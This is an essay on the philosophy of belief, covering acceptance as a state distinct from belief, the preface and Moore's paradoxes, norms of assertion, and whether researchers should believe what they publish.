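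Singh compares believing something to being in a committed relationship. When Jacky commits herself to Joan, she becomes answerable for how she treats Joan. She can't excuse herself by saying she committed to Joan but never to what that involves. Similarly, believers become answerable to questions and criticisms about whether what they believe is true. They can't say they never agreed to consider the evidence, because for most questions that is the only way to try to get the answer right.

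In Buleandra's example, John decides that global warming is a myth because his town is having its coldest winter on record. Lisa points out that global warming also makes temperatures vary more. We expect John either to answer her or to change his mind, but we wouldn't expect the woman on the Skywalk to give evidence for her dizziness.

The commitment Singh describes is narrower than Ruth's epistemic commitment to the bridge's being safe. It mainly concerns when someone should regard a proposition as true, and only secondarily what she should do once she regards it that way. This helps to explain how someone can keep a belief while acting against it. If Jacky forgets Joan's birthday, we blame her because she is committed to Joan; we don't conclude that she never was. Similarly, when Schwitzgebel's Ben drives to the bridge out of habit, he fails to live up to his belief that it is closed,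 but he can still believe it. If his belief were only a disposition to act as if the bridge were closed, every such lapse would be some evidence that he didn't fully believe it.

On Singh's account, someone can still be committed despite wishful thinking and other biases, but not if she is completely indifferent to the evidence. Nor can she knowingly base a belief on considerations she thinks are irrelevant to its truth. This suggests a way to check sincere-sounding words without offering a bet. If a man insists that a bridge is safe but doesn't care what the engineers found, he probably doesn't have the kind of belief Singh describes.

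### Mistakes about oneself, and minds without words

One objection to the judgement view is that people can be wrong about what they believe. Its defenders can reply that a judgement about the world is different from a judgement about oneself. Suppose a woman says she believes her brother is honest, because she thinks of herself as a loyal sister. When she asks herself whether he took some missing money, she concludes that he did. On this view, her conclusion settles what she believes, and her earlier remark was a mistake about herself.

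This reply is harder for Singh to give. He thinks that when someone says "I believe that the bridge is safe", she is expressing a commitment about the bridge, not describing her own mind. This neatly explains why it sounds absurd to say "The bridge is safe, but I don't believe that it is", because the speaker expresses a commitment and the lack of it at the same time. But it also makes it harder to explain how she could sincerely say that she believes something and be wrong about whether she believes it.

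Self-deception is difficult for any version of the view. Gendler describes a mother who believes that her child has committed a terrible crime but manages to represent things, even to herself, as if she believed the opposite. If she thinks about it and sincerely concludes that her child is innocent, the judgement view seems to imply that she believes it. Its defenders could say that her judgement is not a considered one, because she has avoided the evidence. But people form many ordinary beliefs without examining the evidence carefully. Kaplan could say that she would admit her child's guilt if the truth were her only aim. That may be right, but it means that she can't find out what she believes just by asking herself.

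Animals and infants raise a different problem, because they don't make judgments in words. Some philosophers accept that they have no beliefs. Buleandra instead distinguishes two kinds of belief. Adults have conscious beliefs, for which other people can demand reasons. Animals and small children have lower-level beliefs, which shape what they do although they can't state or defend them. He thinks an explanation of how people came to make assertions could start from animal belief, because cooperating creatures benefit from sharing information and penalising deceivers.

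This is a sensible reply, but Buleandra allows that adults can have unconscious beliefs too. Someone whose behaviour conflicts with her words might then have a conscious belief that matches her words and a lower-level belief that matches her behaviour, and we would need a further argument that she really believes only what she says. Gendler thinks that people share alief with animals, so a defender of the judgement view might try to explain animal behaviour as alief. This could work for a horse that shies at a plastic bag, but it works less well for a dog that sees its owner move the biscuits to a new cupboard and goes straight there, because the dog is responding to new information about where they are.

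Adults also believe many things they have never put into words. Singh had presumably never thought about whether he was less than 143 inches tall before he used it as an example. He accepts that his account fits best with beliefs that people have at some point asserted, aloud or in their heads. To cover the rest, he suggests that people are implicitly committed to whatever they could easily work out from their explicit beliefs. Kaplan's view needs no such addition. Under it, the commuter who has never mentioned the bridge believes it is safe, provided that she would prefer to say so if she only wanted to say what was true.

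## The view that acceptance is a second state besides belief

Suppose a lawyer is defending a man on a burglary charge and thinks he did it. At work she reasons from the premise that he is innocent. Someone else must then have had a key, so she sends an investigator to find out who. The neighbour who says she saw him must also be mistaken, so the lawyer visits the street after dark to check the lighting. In the evening she tells her husband that her client is probably guilty, and she would not let the man look after their house.

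On the judgement view, the lawyer believes that her client is guilty. That sounds right, but it leaves much of her reasoning unexplained. On the action view, her reasoning at work counts towards believing that he is innocent, unless we set it aside because she wants to win the case. The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen would say that she is in two different states, believing that her client is guilty and accepting that he is innocent.

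### Cohen's contrasts

Cohen distinguished acceptance from belief in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), and Dellsén quotes his definitions in *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*. For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when the subject comes up, whether or not one is willing to act, speak or reason accordingly. To accept it is to have a policy of including it "among one's premisses for deciding what to do or think" in a particular context.

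People can adopt or drop such a policy at will. Dellsén compares it to a policy of exercising three times a week. The lawyer starts accepting her client's innocence when she takes the case, and she can stop when it ends, but she can't simply decide to feel that he is innocent. Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, says that if he tried to make himself believe on the spot that Salem is the capital of Massachusetts, he "wouldn't know what button to push". The lawyer could try to convince herself by rereading only the evidence for the defence, but this would be slow and might not work. Alston thinks acceptance has limits too, and that a philosopher who has weighed the arguments about free will could not accept that human beings are unconscious automata.

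Belief also comes in degrees, from an inkling to complete certainty, while acceptance on Cohen's account is all or nothing. The lawyer's credence in her client's innocence might be 0.2, and it might rise to 0.3 when the neighbour admits that she wasn't wearing her glasses. But the case the lawyer prepares assumes outright that he is innocent, both before and after the admission.

Someone who accepts several propositions must also accept whatever she can see follows from them. Suppose the lawyer accepts that her client is innocent, that the burglar used a key, and that only her client and his brother had one. She then has to accept that the brother either was the burglar or let someone else use his key. If she can't accept that, she has to give up one of her premises. Belief is different, because a person can feel that each of several things is true without feeling that their consequence is.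 Cohen even held that nobody can accept propositions they know to be inconsistent.

Under Cohen's definition, belief explains very little of what people do. We explain why a commuter walks over a footbridge every morning by saying that he believes it is safe, and the feeling he would have if he thought about it seems the least important part of that explanation. Alston keeps more of the ordinary idea of belief. He expects someone who believes a proposition to say yes when asked about it, to feel that it is so, to believe what she thinks follows from it, to use it as a premise, to be surprised if it turns out to be false, and to act appropriately. Someone who accepts the proposition without believing it will tend to do nearly all of this, though perhaps with more hesitation. She lacks the feeling that it is so, which other people can't observe.

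Accepting something also takes more than acting as if it were true. Dellsén points out that a person who just happens to act that way has no policy of doing so. So Ben, in Schwitzgebel's example, does not accept that a bridge is open, even though he keeps driving to it after reading that it is closed. Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, reaches the same conclusion about a driver who sets out for a restaurant and absent-mindedly heads for home.

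### Planning on a cost one does not expect

The philosopher Michael Bratman reached a similar distinction by thinking about plans. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992), he argues that beliefs are not the only cognitive attitudes that guide what we do. People have limited time and mental capacity, and they need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. Bratman says they therefore make partial plans and fill in the details as they go, which is easier if they can treat some things as settled.

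His best example is a construction project. He has to decide now whether to do all the work at once or in two parts, and each subcontractor can give him only a range of possible costs. Suppose the carpenter says $30,000 to $40,000, the plumber $10,000 to $16,000 and the electrician $8,000 to $12,000, and he has $62,000 to spend. To be cautious, he takes it for granted that every bill will be at the top of its range. The total is then $68,000, which he can't afford, so he splits the project in two. But if someone offered him a bet on the total, with a prize for the closest guess, he might guess $58,000, the sum of the midpoints.

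Anyone who saw only the man's plans would think he expected to pay $68,000. So people can act on a proposition, as well as say it, without believing it. When the tour guide calls a bridge safe and then takes the long way round, his conduct gives us a reason to doubt his words. But the man's conduct fits the figure he is using, and we would have to see him in another situation, such as the bet, to find out that he doesn't believe it.

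In this case, running out of money halfway through would be worse than splitting the project unnecessarily. Loyalty can also be a reason to take something for granted. Bratman imagines having a close friend who insists he is innocent of a terrible crime, although the evidence against him is strong. It may be reasonable to take the friend's innocence for granted when planning a dinner party, and so to invite him, but not when serving on the jury. Sometimes people have to assume something in order to plan at all. For example, a soldier writes home in the morning that he may not live through the day, and then plans his tour of the battlefield as if he will.

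Bratman denies that acceptance is belief, mere supposition or mere pretence. It differs from belief because it can reasonably change with the context. It would be strange to believe that a friend is innocent for the purposes of dinner but not for the purposes of a trial. It differs from supposition because people rely on it in deciding what to do. A mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime number, in order to show that there isn't, doesn't rely on it in this way. And a man who divides up a construction project because of a figure he has assumed isn't pretending, since he really does divide up the work.

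The claim about belief is open to dispute. Clarke argues in *Assertion, Belief, and Context* that belief changes with context, because whether someone counts as believing something depends on which possibilities she is considering. Weatherson would agree. He thinks that people switch beliefs as they switch maps, and his idea of belief is very close to Cohen's definition of acceptance. But the construction case is hard to describe this way. While the man adds up the top figures, he can be telling a friend that he will probably have money left over. He is still considering lower costs, and in fact he expects them.

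### Scientific theories and religious doctrines

Bas van Fraassen used "acceptance" for scientists' attitude toward their theories. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he argued that a scientist can accept a theory without believing that it is true. She need only believe that it is empirically adequate, which means that its claims about observable things and events are true, whether or not anyone ever observes them. For example, a scientist who accepts the theory that a gas consists of tiny molecules in motion believes that the theory is right about every pressure gauge and thermometer, but she may have no opinion on whether molecules exist.

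Van Fraassen thought that acceptance also includes a commitment. No theory is ever complete, so a scientist who accepts one joins a research programme and undertakes to deal with new phenomena using the theory's concepts. This commitment can't be true or false, though later results may vindicate it. Unlike the lawyer, who believes that what she accepts is false, van Fraassen's scientist believes a large part of what she accepts.

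Alston uses the distinction to describe Christians who have doubts. Some Christians are as sure of the resurrection as they are that their friends and family exist. Others don't feel sure when they think about it, but they commit themselves to the doctrine and pray, worship and make decisions on the basis of it. They may get less comfort from their faith, and sometimes suspect that it is all in their minds. Alston insists that they are not pretending, because they accept the doctrine *as true*. He contrasts this with adopting a working hypothesis, which someone can do for a limited purpose without taking a stand on whether it is true.

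Alston's idea of acceptance is more demanding than Cohen's. The lawyer takes no such stand on her client's innocence, so in Alston's terms she seems to have only a working assumption. His non-religious example is a philosopher who finds the arguments for free will stronger than those against it. She announces that people have free will, defends this position and draws conclusions from it, but the opposing arguments still trouble her too much to feel sure.

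Alston suspects that a significant proportion of committed Christians today accept their doctrines without firmly believing them. He admits that he has no statistics. His evidence comes from spiritual autobiographies, and the ones he quotes are by philosophers, who are probably more prone to doubt than most churchgoers. One of them, Jeff Jordan, doesn't fit Alston's description. Jordan calls his faith a hope and not a belief, and says that Christianity might turn out to be false, but he doesn't think this very likely. Many people would say that someone who thinks a doctrine is probably true, and lives by it, believes it without being certain. Alston himself is inclined to reserve "belief" for cases where there is no doubt, although he goes along with the more usual view that belief comes in degrees. On that view, fewer people count as accepting without believing.

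### The preface problem

The strongest argument for a second state comes from logic. Kaplan's historian has a credence of 0.99 in each of her book's 100 independent claims, so her credence that at least one is mistaken is about 0.63. She could sensibly say in the preface that the book probably contains a mistake, and if the book were longer, she could say so more firmly. But if the book contains a mistake, its claims can't all be true. David Makinson described this problem, known as the preface paradox, in 1965.

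Suppose people believe any proposition to which they give a credence of at least 0.9. The historian believes each of her claims. She also believes that the first ten are all true, since 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.904, but not that the first eleven are, since 0.99¹¹ is about 0.895. If the book made 230 claims, her credence that it contained a mistake would be just over 0.9. She would then believe every claim in the book and also that at least one was false.

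*Reasoning without the conjunction closure* traces the paradox to three principles that seem plausible separately. People should believe whatever they have a high enough credence in; if they believe several things, they should believe their conjunction; and they should never believe both a proposition and its negation. Foley rejects the principle about conjunctions. Kaplan rejects the link between belief and high credence, so he can say that the historian should believe her book contains no mistakes.

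The philosopher David Christensen objects that this would commit her to far too much. She presumably thinks that anyone who writes a long book without a single mistake is amazingly lucky, so she should believe that she is amazingly lucky. If she also believes that the author of any such book will soon win a lucrative prize, and that she would spend the money on a sports car, she should believe that she will soon be driving a sports car.

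Foley can explain why someone who believes a few premises should not deny what follows from them, but his explanation fails when there are many premises. With a threshold of 0.9 and three independent premises, her credence that the conclusion is false can be at most 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. Dellsén points out that with 22 premises the limit rises above 0.9, so she could believe all 22 and still believe that their conclusion was false. It seems implausible that an argument should lose its force at the twenty-second premise. Foley also can't explain why she should believe the conclusion. If she has a credence of 0.94 in each of two independent claims, her credence that both are true is about 0.88, so she would believe each of them but not both together.

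Dellsén proposes that the requirements to be consistent and to accept what follows from one's claims apply to a kind of acceptance, not to belief. He calls it noetic acceptance, from the Greek *nous*, often translated as "understanding". To accept a claim in this way is to have a policy of treating it as given whenever one explains a particular phenomenon. The historian uses her claims to explain European emigration to North America, including why so many of the early emigrants were Irish. If her claims contradicted one another, or if she used them but refused to use what followed from them, she would not really understand the emigration.

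She doesn't have to believe the claims, though. Dellsén imagines a physicist who can't bring herself to believe in atoms but uses atomic theory to explain Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. He thinks it would be absurd to say that she doesn't understand Brownian motion just because she doesn't believe in atoms.

The historian can now admit in her preface that she has probably made a mistake. This remark is about her book and doesn't help explain why Europeans emigrated, so it isn't among the claims that have to be consistent. She must be prepared to use all 100 claims together in her explanations, but she doesn't have to be confident that they are all true. She also doesn't have to expect a sports car, because her opinions about book prizes aren't among her premises about emigration. Cohen could not give this answer because he required consistency in every context.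 He had to say that an author can't rationally assert in the preface that the book contains a mistake.

The proposal depends on separating one subject from another. Dellsén's hardest test is physics, where quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible, but physicists accept each for its own phenomena. He thinks his rule permits this. The rule also explains why physicists want a unified theory, since some things they would like to understand involve both. This is a point in his favour, but he gives no general way to tell where one phenomenon ends and another begins.

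Dellsén also disagrees with Bratman about practical decisions. He thinks rational people should make these using only their credences, without treating anything uncertain as given. You might sensibly choose a seafood restaurant because there's a small chance it has clams, without believing or accepting that it does. By this standard, the man with the construction project should work out how likely each total is and weigh the consequences. But people don't always have exact credences. Lennertz, in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, suggests that someone with only a vague degree of confidence can decide what to do by accepting a precise claim about the probabilities. If so, even someone who decides using probabilities may need acceptance.

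### Paglieri's reduction

Paglieri thinks we can describe all these people without adding a second basic state to belief. On his account, van Fraassen's acceptance is simply a belief that a theory is empirically adequate, plus a commitment to work with it. Van Fraassen said much the same, so he could agree that acceptance has these parts, but his scientist would still be relying on a theory she doesn't believe.

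The reduction is more damaging to Bratman, who says that we need to recognise acceptance as well as belief. Paglieri replies that the beliefs and desires of the man with the construction project are enough to explain why he splits it. The man believes that the costs could reach the top of the range, though this is unlikely, and that he would then be in serious financial trouble, which he wants to avoid. The man with the accused friend can have the same beliefs about the crime at the dinner party and in court, but at dinner he wants to be loyal and in court he wants to reach the truth. The soldier is determined to do his duty and thinks that despair would stop him.

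These explanations convincingly show why the man uses the figure of $68,000, but they don't explain what he does with it. Another man with the same beliefs and goals might reach the same decision without ever taking $68,000 for granted, by estimating the probability of each possible total and comparing the risk of running out of money with the nuisance of splitting the project. The two men differ in the same way as Weatherson's two baseball fans, who chose the same bet by different reasoning. The beliefs and goals Paglieri cites are enough to explain the decision, but saying that the first man accepted something also helps describe how he reasoned, even if his beliefs and goals led him to accept it.

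Paglieri does keep a place for acceptance, as a conditional disposition. On his account, someone who believes a proposition is ready to act on it no matter what, while someone who accepts it is ready to do so only in certain circumstances. This explains why acceptance changes with context although the person's mind stays the same. But this standard for belief is too strict, because hardly anyone is ready to act on a belief no matter what. If Stella's refusal to bet her life for a penny showed that she only accepts that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, people would have very few beliefs.

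### Whether scientists believe their theories

Cohen thought that scientists should accept their theories and would do better not to believe them, because belief might make them slower to change their minds when new evidence or a better theory came along. There are other reasons for caution, such as the simplifications and known anomalies in many theories. Jones replies that such reasons show at most that scientists *should not* believe their theories. To find out whether they do believe them, we have to look at how they behave.

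He uses the test described earlier. A lawyer can admit that she treats her client as innocent because it is her job, but believers can't give that kind of reason for a belief without weakening it. So if scientists refuse to explain their commitments in that way, this suggests they believe their theories.

Jones's best evidence comes from the sociologists Gerald Gilbert and Michael Mulkay, who interviewed biochemists during a dispute in the 1970s about oxidative phosphorylation, a process by which cells store energy. Biochemists on each side attributed their own view to the experiments and their opponents' views to dogmatism, strong personalities or having too much invested in a theory to give it up. Jones also cites the virologist Jonas Salk, who headed the institute where the sociologist Bruno Latour spent two years observing a laboratory. The resulting book explained scientists' commitments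 by factors other than evidence, and Salk said in his foreword that he found it "slightly uncomfortable or even painful in places".

One objection is that scientists may have a social rule against admitting to other motives. Jones answers that people avoid such admissions in every kind of theoretical debate, not only in science. This doesn't settle the matter, because the same rule could apply in all of those debates.

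Cohen can better reply that he said people *can* accept something for practical reasons, not that they always do. A biochemist might accept a theory because the experiments favour it, without feeling that it is true. If interviewers asked why she favoured it, she would cite the experiments, and she would be annoyed if a sociologist attributed her choice to her career. The interviews would look the same whether she believed the theory or only accepted it. The evidence doesn't count against van Fraassen either, because Jones treats believing that a theory is empirically adequate as a commitment to the truth of something.

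Jones grants that a full defence of his conclusion would need much more structured evidence, and that scientists may sometimes accept theories without believing them. To find out whether they believe a theory, it would probably be more useful to observe what they say and do when their work doesn't call for it, as when the lawyer talks to her husband in the evening, than to ask them why they favour it.

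## What a speaker takes on by asserting something

When the lawyer in the burglary case tells her husband that her client is probably guilty, he concludes that she believes it, without having to offer her a bet or watch how she behaves. We learn a great deal about other people's beliefs this way, even though people sometimes lie or are wrong about what they believe. There are two main explanations of why this usually works. One is that assertion has a rule, which a speaker breaks if she says something she doesn't believe. The other is that asserting something is like promising, because the speaker makes herself answerable for what she says, whatever she privately thinks.

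### Moore's paradox

Both explanations must account for Moore's paradox, the absurdity of sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Páez (2020) points out in *Moore's Paradox and the logic of belief* that such a sentence can be true, but nobody could use it literally. The absurdity arises only when a speaker talks about her own present beliefs. She can sensibly say "It's raining, but my friend doesn't believe it" or "It was raining, but I didn't believe it."

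Moore's own explanation of why it is odd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it" is still the standard one, according to *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026). By asserting that it is raining, the speaker implies that she believes it, which conflicts with the second half of the sentence. "It is raining, but it isn't" is a different kind of mistake, because it can't be true no matter who says it.

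If this is right, the sentence should not sound absurd when the speaker isn't asserting the first half. Suppose a teacher asks her pupils to read out the sentence on their worksheets and add a comment. Robin reads, "The side gate is closed," and adds, "but I don't believe that." This is sensible, because Robin was only reading from the worksheet.

Iskra Fileva and Linda Brakel think that a Moorean position can occasionally be rational even when the speaker means both halves. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with a visitor to a glass skywalk who says that it is safe but that she doesn't believe it is. Her evidence for the first half comes from the engineers, and her evidence for the second is that she keeps stepping back and expecting the glass to give way. Gendler would reply that such a visitor usually does believe the skywalk is safe, and that her fear is only an alief. In that case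 the second half of her remark is false, though understandable.

### How people judge Moorean sentences

Philosophers long relied on their own sense of how bad Moorean sentences are. *Moore perspective-taking* (Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández, 2026) reports six experiments that tested these judgments with 600 people. Participants found Moorean sentences like "It is raining, but I don't think that" more acceptable than contradictions like "It is raining, but it isn't", but less acceptable than ordinary sentences like "It is raining, but it's okay." This fits the standard explanation, on which Moorean sentences are defective but not contradictory. Language models mostly rank the three kinds of sentence in the same order.

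The Moorean sentences became more acceptable when the first half could express someone else's point of view. In "The train arrives at noon, but I think it won't," a listener can take the first half as a report of the timetable, much as Robin's classmates know that the sentence about the gate comes from the worksheet. But none of these changes made the Moorean sentences as acceptable as the ordinary ones.

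Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández conclude that the sentences sound bad because listeners automatically work out what a speaker has in mind. The ranking was the same when the speaker was an artificial agent such as ChatGPT. If their explanation is right, people apparently treat a chatbot's statements as signs of what it thinks, at least while judging sentences. People may instead apply the same standard to any statement, without thinking about the speaker's mind.

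Pascale Willemsen and Lucien Baumgartner used Moore's paradox to test moral expressivism, the theory that calling an act wrong expresses disapproval of it, just as saying that it is raining expresses a belief. If the theory is right, "Murder is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it" should sound about as bad as Moore's sentence. Bauer (2026), in *Talk*, reprints their summary of a pre-registered study with 1,200 participants. The researchers varied whether the moral word was general, such as "wrong", or more descriptive, such as "cruel", and whether it was positive or negative. They also varied whether the sentence was in the first or third person, and whether it denied a belief or disapproval.

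Participants found it largely acceptable to call an action wrong without disapproving of it. So a speaker can apparently deny having an attitude that usually goes with her statement, as long as that attitude isn't belief. Some participants may have taken "I don't disapprove" to mean "It doesn't bother me", or "wrong" to mean "against the rules". The result would then be less of a problem for expressivists, but belief would still be the attitude that people find hardest to separate from a plain statement.

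### Assertion as governed by a rule

John Searle held that anyone who asserts something expresses a belief in it, even if she is lying. Many philosophers go further and say that assertion has a norm, a rule about when it is proper to assert something, but they disagree about what the rule requires. Under a belief norm, people should assert only what they believe; under a justification norm, only what they have good grounds for; and under the knowledge norm, whose best-known defender is Timothy Williamson, only what they know.

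The norms give different verdicts on Robin when she says, "It is raining":

| Robin's situation | Belief norm | Justification norm | Knowledge norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining, and she believes it on a hunch | Proper | Improper | Improper |
| It is raining, and she has good evidence but doesn't believe it | Improper | Proper | Improper, if knowledge requires belief |
| She hears water on the roof and believes it is rain, but it is a sprinkler | Proper | Proper | Improper |

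The knowledge norm offers an explanation of Moore's paradox. Suppose Robin knew both halves of "It is raining, but I don't know that it is." Knowing the first half, she would know that it is raining. But people can only know what is true, so if she knew the second half, she would not know that it is raining. This is a contradiction, so nobody can know the whole sentence, and under the knowledge norm nobody should assert it. The same reasoning applies to "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", provided that people believe whatever they know.

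The belief norm does less well here. Robin could believe that it is raining and also believe, correctly, that she doesn't know it. Under the belief norm she could then properly say, "It is raining, but I don't know that it is," which sounds nearly as odd as Moore's sentence. The lottery player's hesitation also counts in favour of the knowledge norm.

But the knowledge norm seems harsh on Robin when she mistakes the sprinkler for rain, since she has been careful. Its defenders can say that she broke the rule but isn't to blame. Buckwalter (2022), in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, compares such cases to that of a driver who speeds because someone secretly tampered with his speedometer.

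In experiments, participants tended to judge that people should say something only if it is true, which seemed to settle part of this dispute. Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, question the experimenters' assumption that judgements about what someone "should say" reveal when an assertion is proper. Participants might think that Robin shouldn't say it is raining simply because it would be better to tell people the truth, without thinking that she has broken any rule of assertion.

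### Assertion as an undertaking

The philosopher Robert Brandom thinks that asserting a proposition consists in taking on a commitment to it. The speaker becomes responsible for defending the claim if someone challenges it, and other people are entitled to hold her to it. Bart Geurts similarly holds that she commits to her listener that she will act in keeping with what she has said.

These commitments are obligations, not states of mind. In *Knowledge requires commitment (instead of belief)*, Tebben (2017) compares them to the obligations of someone selling a car. Only the owner is entitled to sell it, but a thief who sells it is also obliged to hand it over. Similarly, only someone with evidence is entitled to assert that a bridge is safe. A liar who says so without evidence takes on the same obligation as an honest speaker, and people can fairly complain when she refuses to cross.

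This account easily explains why lies count as assertions, but its explanation of Moore's paradox is less direct. If Ruth only undertakes to stand by the claim that it is raining, why shouldn't she add that she doesn't believe it? Promises suggest an answer. "I promise to come on Friday, but I don't intend to" sounds absurd, although people can make promises that they don't intend to keep. The speaker invites her friend to rely on her while giving him a reason not to. Ruth does much the same when she tells her friend that it is raining and adds that she doesn't believe it.

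A speaker's obligation to defend a claim and act on it also explains why an assertion is usually a sign of belief. She will generally prefer claims she thinks are true, since claims she doesn't believe are likely to get her into trouble. This reason is weaker when nobody will check what she says, or when she has a good reason to stand by something she doesn't believe.

### Lackey's teacher

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes someone with such a reason, in a case that Tebben quotes in *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*. A devout Christian who teaches fourth grade believes in creationism as part of her faith, though she recognises that the scientific evidence against it is overwhelming. She thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports and that it would be wrong to impose her religion on her pupils. So she tells them that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*,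 though she doesn't believe it.

Lackey thinks the teacher has done nothing improper, and many philosophers agree. Lackey calls such statements selfless assertions. They are a problem for the belief norm, and also for the knowledge norm if knowledge requires belief. She prefers a justification norm, on which a speaker should assert something only if it would be reasonable for her to believe it and she says it at least partly for that reason. The teacher meets this standard. The teacher's lack of belief doesn't matter on the undertaking account either. She has told the class how humans evolved, and if a pupil asks how anyone knows that, she owes him an answer and can give a good one.

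Defenders of the knowledge norm usually reply that Lackey has misdescribed the case. The philosopher John Turri suggests that the teacher does believe what she tells the class. He gave people similar stories, leaving out the statement that the speaker lacked the belief. Most thought that her assertion was proper and that she believed and knew what she said. In a second version, he stated explicitly that she didn't believe it, and most people still said that she did.

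Tebben objects that Lackey stipulates that the teacher lacks the belief, so people who ignore this are judging a different case. Tebben is right, but Turri's results still weaken Lackey's argument. If people find it hard to imagine a teacher who says this without believing it, they may approve of her statement because they are picturing one who does believe it. It would be more useful to survey only people who accept that she doesn't believe what she says, and ask them whether she should say it.

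Turri also suggests that the teacher isn't speaking for herself. When a copywriter writes that a toothpaste will freshen your breath, the toothpaste company is making the claim. Perhaps the school or the educational establishment similarly makes its claims through the teacher. Ivan Milić suggests instead that she is asserting only that humans evolved from *Homo erectus* *according to the best available evidence*. She believes and knows this. If someone challenged her, she would only need to defend this weaker claim, and it wouldn't be odd for her to add that she personally prefers another account.

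Tebben answers both suggestions by changing the story. Suppose the teacher thinks it is irrational to base her beliefs about human origins on faith, and wishes she could stop. At home she tells her children that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they reply, "But Mom, you don't even believe that!" She is not speaking for a school now. Telling them what the evidence supports wouldn't be enough, because they want to know why they should trust the evidence over her faith. She has to argue that evidence is the better guide to the truth, so she is defending the claim about evolution itself.

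Tebben's other example is Bruno, who is depressed and believes that his life will be full of sorrow. He also knows that this belief comes from his illness. He looks at his loving family and stable job and, trying to tell his wife the truth, tells her that he has a happy future ahead of him.

These examples show that selfless assertions are possible, but not that Lackey's original teacher makes one, because that teacher doesn't regard her faith as a mistake. If she believes in creationism and thinks her faith is a good reason to do so, it is hard to see why she would tell her pupils the opposite on her own behalf. Turri or Milić may well be right about her.

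Pascal Engel would say that the teacher *accepts* the claim about evolution because of her job. Tebben doubts this if the teacher is only afraid of losing her job. She would then be reasoning from the premise that she will be fired if she doesn't act as though evolution is true, rather than from the premise that evolution is true. The lawyer in the burglary case does reason from the premise that her client is innocent. The revised teacher could accept evolution in this fuller sense, because she thinks the evidence shows it is true.

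### Whether researchers should believe what they publish

Researchers face a version of the teacher's problem when they publish conclusions they doubt. Buckwalter defends a belief norm for academic publishing, under which authors should generally believe their central claims, their main evidence and their account of how they obtained it. They needn't believe every sentence, since they may assume something to refute it.

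Alexandra Plakias argues that philosophers may publish without belief. One of her examples is a researcher who does not believe non-naturalism, the view that moral facts are not natural facts, but finds a good reply to an objection against it. Another is a graduate student who publishes an argument against a popular position while suspecting that the position is right and that some of the evidence against it is false. A norm against publishing without belief might keep both papers out of print, although other researchers could learn from them. Plakias also worries that cautious people would be at a disadvantage under such a norm. Nobody can simply decide to believe something, so researchers who need more evidence before they believe a claim would publish less than their more credulous colleagues.

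Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright reject the norm for all the public claims that scientists make. One of their cases is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued in 1907 and 1908 that X-rays and gamma rays might be, or almost surely were, made of matter. His letters suggest he thought only that this was the best model available. Collaborations cause further difficulty, because some physics papers have thousands of authors. If each of a thousand authors independently had a 99% chance of believing the main conclusion, the chance that they all believed it would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Real authors share evidence and talk to one another, so the true chance would be higher, but it would be surprising if none of them ever had doubts.

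Buckwalter replies to most of these objections by recommending more careful wording. Plakias's first researcher believes that she has answered an objection to non-naturalism, so she can say that without claiming that non-naturalism is true. A researcher who isn't convinced that we live in a computer simulation can write that the evidence strongly suggests it. Co-authors who disagree can weaken their main claim until they all believe it. Buckwalter thinks this improves papers, because it makes authors match their claims to their evidence. He points out that Bragg himself hedged in some of his articles.

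Buckwalter's other main argument concerns trust. Readers can't check most of what happens in a laboratory, or look up every source a historian cites, so they have to assume that authors are sincere. If journals had no rule against publishing what one thinks is false, hoaxes would be acceptable. Referees would waste time on them, and researchers and the public would become suspicious of everything else. He admits that nobody has tested these predictions. He also thinks that a belief norm makes the published record slightly more accurate, because people form beliefs in response to evidence, so an author's belief in a claim is at least some evidence that it is true.

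Will Fleisher suggests a compromise in which authors should believe claims they offer as additions to the common stock of evidence, but need not believe claims they put forward to start a debate. Buckwalter objects that people who want to start debates often do so to get attention or advance their careers, so it is even more important to hold them to the norm of believing what they claim.

Fleisher's distinction seems to me​​​​​​ 

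to be on the right lines, because readers depend on an author's sincerity more for some claims than for others. If a paper says that 1,200 people took part in an experiment, readers usually have only the author's word for it. If it then argues for a conclusion from the results, they can assess the argument themselves, and learning that the author has private doubts may tell them little. Weakening a claim until every co-author believes it can also mislead readers, if one stubborn doubter makes the evidence look weaker than it is.

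The undertaking account supports a similar distinction between the graduate student and a hoaxer. Even if the student never believes her conclusion, she can answer her critics, and readers can fairly expect her to disclose her doubts about the evidence. A hoaxer, by contrast, invites readers to rely on claims he plans to disown.

### Knowledge without belief

The teacher is a counterexample to the knowledge norm only if knowing something requires believing it. Tebben argues that it doesn't. He starts from eliminative materialism, the theory that there are no beliefs or other psychological states. Its supporters expect neuroscience to explain behaviour so much better than psychology does that we will give up on beliefs, as chemists gave up on phlogiston.

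Tebben's argument requires only that scientists could discover that this theory was true, not that it is true. When scientists investigate something well and reach the truth, they gain knowledge. So if there were no beliefs, they could come to know that fact, but they couldn't believe it. It follows that someone could know something without believing it. The same argument applies to acceptance, which is also a psychological state.

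Tebben proposes that knowledge instead requires a commitment to the truth of a proposition, together with evidence that entitles the person to make it. Such a commitment is an obligation to reason and act as though the proposition is true, whereas Ruth's epistemic commitment to the bridge's being safe consists in how she actually thinks and acts. Someone who concludes from a timetable that her train arrives at four is no longer entitled to treat the arrival time as an open question, though she might do so anyway.

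On this account, the revised teacher knows that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The claim is true, she has good evidence for it, and she commits herself to it by asserting it. She may not have been committed to it until she spoke, so Tebben has to read the knowledge norm as forbidding people to assert what they don't know, rather than requiring them to know it beforehand. He supports this reading with the example of a general who tells a private, "You are now Lieutenant Smith." The general knows this only because he has just said it.

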